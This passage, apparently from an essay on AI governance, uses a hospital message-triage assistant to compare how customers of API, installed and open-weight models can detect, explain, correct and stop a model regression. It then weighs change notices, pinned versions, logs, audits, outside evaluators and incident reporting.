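The hospital can disconnect the assistant at once, but people would then have to sort 2,000 messages a day. At a minute each, that is more than 33 hours of work, or over four full shifts. If the hospital has moved the nurses who did this work to other jobs, it would struggle to get the messages sorted without the assistant.

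With an installed copy, the model changes only when the hospital installs a new version, which it can test first. If it skips the test and the alarm sounds ten days later, it can run the same messages through both versions and put the old one back that afternoon. To find out why the new version misses these cases, the hospital would need the developer. The developer can't see the hospital's traffic, so the hospital would have to send examples with the patients' details removed, and then wait for another version.

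If the hospital runs an open-weight model itself, its own technical team probably caused the change, for example by fine-tuning the model on recent messages. The team can restore the old weights, look for the cause in the data it used and retrain the model, but this work requires specialists. If a contractor did the fine-tuning and left no records, the hospital may understand its own model little better than it would a closed one.

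| | API access | Installed copy | In-house open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hospital, by checking messages. The developer sees the traffic but not which cases were really urgent | Hospital only | Hospital only |
| Explain | Mainly the developer or another supplier | Hospital can trace the fault to a version; the developer may know the reason | Hospital, if it has specialists and records |
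| Correct | Hospital can change its own prompt and rules; the developer can restore or retrain the model | Hospital can reinstall the old version; only the developer can retrain | Hospital can restore or retrain the model |
| Stop | Hospital for its own assistant; the developer for every customer | Hospital | Hospital |

In all three cases, the hospital depends on its own checks to notice the problem. Controlling the weights helps much more with explaining and correcting the problem than with noticing it. The table lists the powers of the hospital as a whole, and the nurse who finds the seventh error may have none of them. She needs to know whom to call, and that person needs the authority to act. The patients don't appear in the table because each sees only one message. A woman whose urgent message waits two days may complain, but she can't tell that the error rate has quadrupled.

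### Change notices and pinned versions

A contract or a law can give an API customer some of the control it lacks. None of the experiments above tested such measures, so the argument for them relies on past incidents and on examples like this one.

Advance notice of a change improves epistemic access. Suppose the developer announces a new model two weeks ahead and lets customers try it. The hospital keeps 1,000 past messages for which nurses have agreed the right answers. It would expect the old model to miss about 5 urgent cases in this set and the new one to miss about 20. An alarm set to go off at 12 misses would have about a 98 per cent chance of catching the change before the new model sorted any live messages, and about a 0.5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

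Without notice of a change, the hospital could run the same test every night. It would usually detect the change within a day, after about 30 extra missed cases, but it would pay for 50% more messages. Notice therefore saves money, prevents those first errors, and shows the hospital where to look for the cause.

Developers change their services often, and a customer notified of every small change would soon stop reading the notices. Detailed notices about filters could also help people evade the filters. Together AI's notice about its redirected model helped only the customers who saw it, and in a longer chain somebody also has to forward the notice to the hospital.

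A pinned version gives the customer limited causal power, because the customer can refuse a change until the old version expires. The promise to keep a version fixed has to cover more than the weights, because a new filter can change how the same model behaves, as one did with Claude Fable 5. But developers may need to update their filters within hours to block a new jailbreak, so a workable contract might let them make urgent safety changes immediately and require them to report those changes the same day.

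Pinning uses the developer's computing capacity, and the customer goes without improvements. It is most useful if the old and new versions overlap for a few weeks, so that the hospital can run both on the same messages. The new model misses 40 urgent cases a day and the old one 10, so the old one catches at least 30 that the new one misses. The models disagree on all of these, so a nurse who reviewed every disagreement would see at least 30 missed cases on the first day, whereas a random sample of 50 messages would contain about one. However, the hospital has to pay for a second model, the nurse may have more than 50 disagreements to read, and the method can't reveal cases that both models miss.

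### Logs and audit rights

The hospital already has a record of what it sent and received. Fuller logs would also show which version of the model answered, whether a filter intervened and whether another company's instructions had changed. They would improve epistemic access mostly after an error, by helping the hospital find the cause. Anthropic's API already identifies the model that answered, so part of this is clearly feasible.

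Fuller logs also create more copies of patients' messages that could leak, and they may reveal how a developer's safeguards work. Kun notes that disclosure for accountability can conflict with safety, privacy and intellectual property. A narrow log would avoid much of this. It could record the version number, the filter's decision and a short code that changes whenever anyone edits a prompt. Without seeing the text, the hospital would then know when its software firm had changed a prompt, and could ask why.

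An audit right goes further, because it lets the customer or its representative examine a supplier's records and tests. Kun describes a review in which Ojewale and colleagues sorted 435 AI auditing tools into seven stages, from discovering that a system is in use to publicising the results. Kun notes that none of these stages consists of changing the AI. An audit therefore gives the customer knowledge but little causal power, unless the contract attaches a consequence to the findings. For example, the contract could let the hospital return to the old version if an auditor finds that the new one misses urgent cases in more than 1 per cent of messages.

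A single hospital would struggle to get such a clause. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a large supplier depends little on any one customer, and smaller customers usually have to accept standard terms. Hospitals could negotiate together and share the cost of an auditor. In some industries, buyers' demands are enough to get products tested. Makers of networking equipment test for compatibility because nobody would buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that worked with only some devices. Kun thinks neither market pressure nor legal requirements are yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable.

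### Outside evaluators and incident reports

Most hospitals could not examine a model themselves even if the developer let them. An outside evaluator with deeper access could do it for many customers at once. It could run the hospital's test messages through the old and new versions, with the filters on and off, to find out whether the weights or the filters caused the extra misses. Ordinary API access doesn't allow that comparison.

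Evaluators may need access to documents and staff as well as the model, since testing alone can miss a rare practice such as the hidden restriction on Fable 5. But giving more people access to the weights makes theft more likely. Evaluators who rely on a developer's goodwill may also hesitate to criticise it, so they may lack the fitting intentions an overseer needs. Evaluators can't stop or correct the model, so their findings help the hospital only if it receives them in time and can act on them.

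Incident reporting spreads one customer's knowledge to others. Suppose ten similar hospitals use the same model, and each checks 50 messages a day. If they pool their counts, they reach 500 checks in one day instead of ten days. The alarm at seven works just as well as before, but each hospital has had only about 30 extra missed cases by then instead of 300. The hospitals would have to define errors the same way and share their results daily.

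Reports take staff time and can expose a hospital or developer to lawsuits. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. A long incident form could have the same effect. Companies may also choose what to reveal, as California alleges OpenAI did with incidents during its tests.

The AI Act has a section on sharing information about serious incidents, but a harmful change can fall below the threshold for reporting if it looks like a series of ordinary mistakes. The old model already missed 10 urgent cases a day, so no single report of a missed case would show that the number had risen to 40. A useful reporting system would therefore collect error rates as well as individual cases.

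Reports about open-weight models have no obvious recipient. If the hospital finds a fault in the original weights, it can tell the developer. The developer can publish a warning but has no list of everyone running a copy, so other hospitals would have to sign up for warnings and install the correction themselves.
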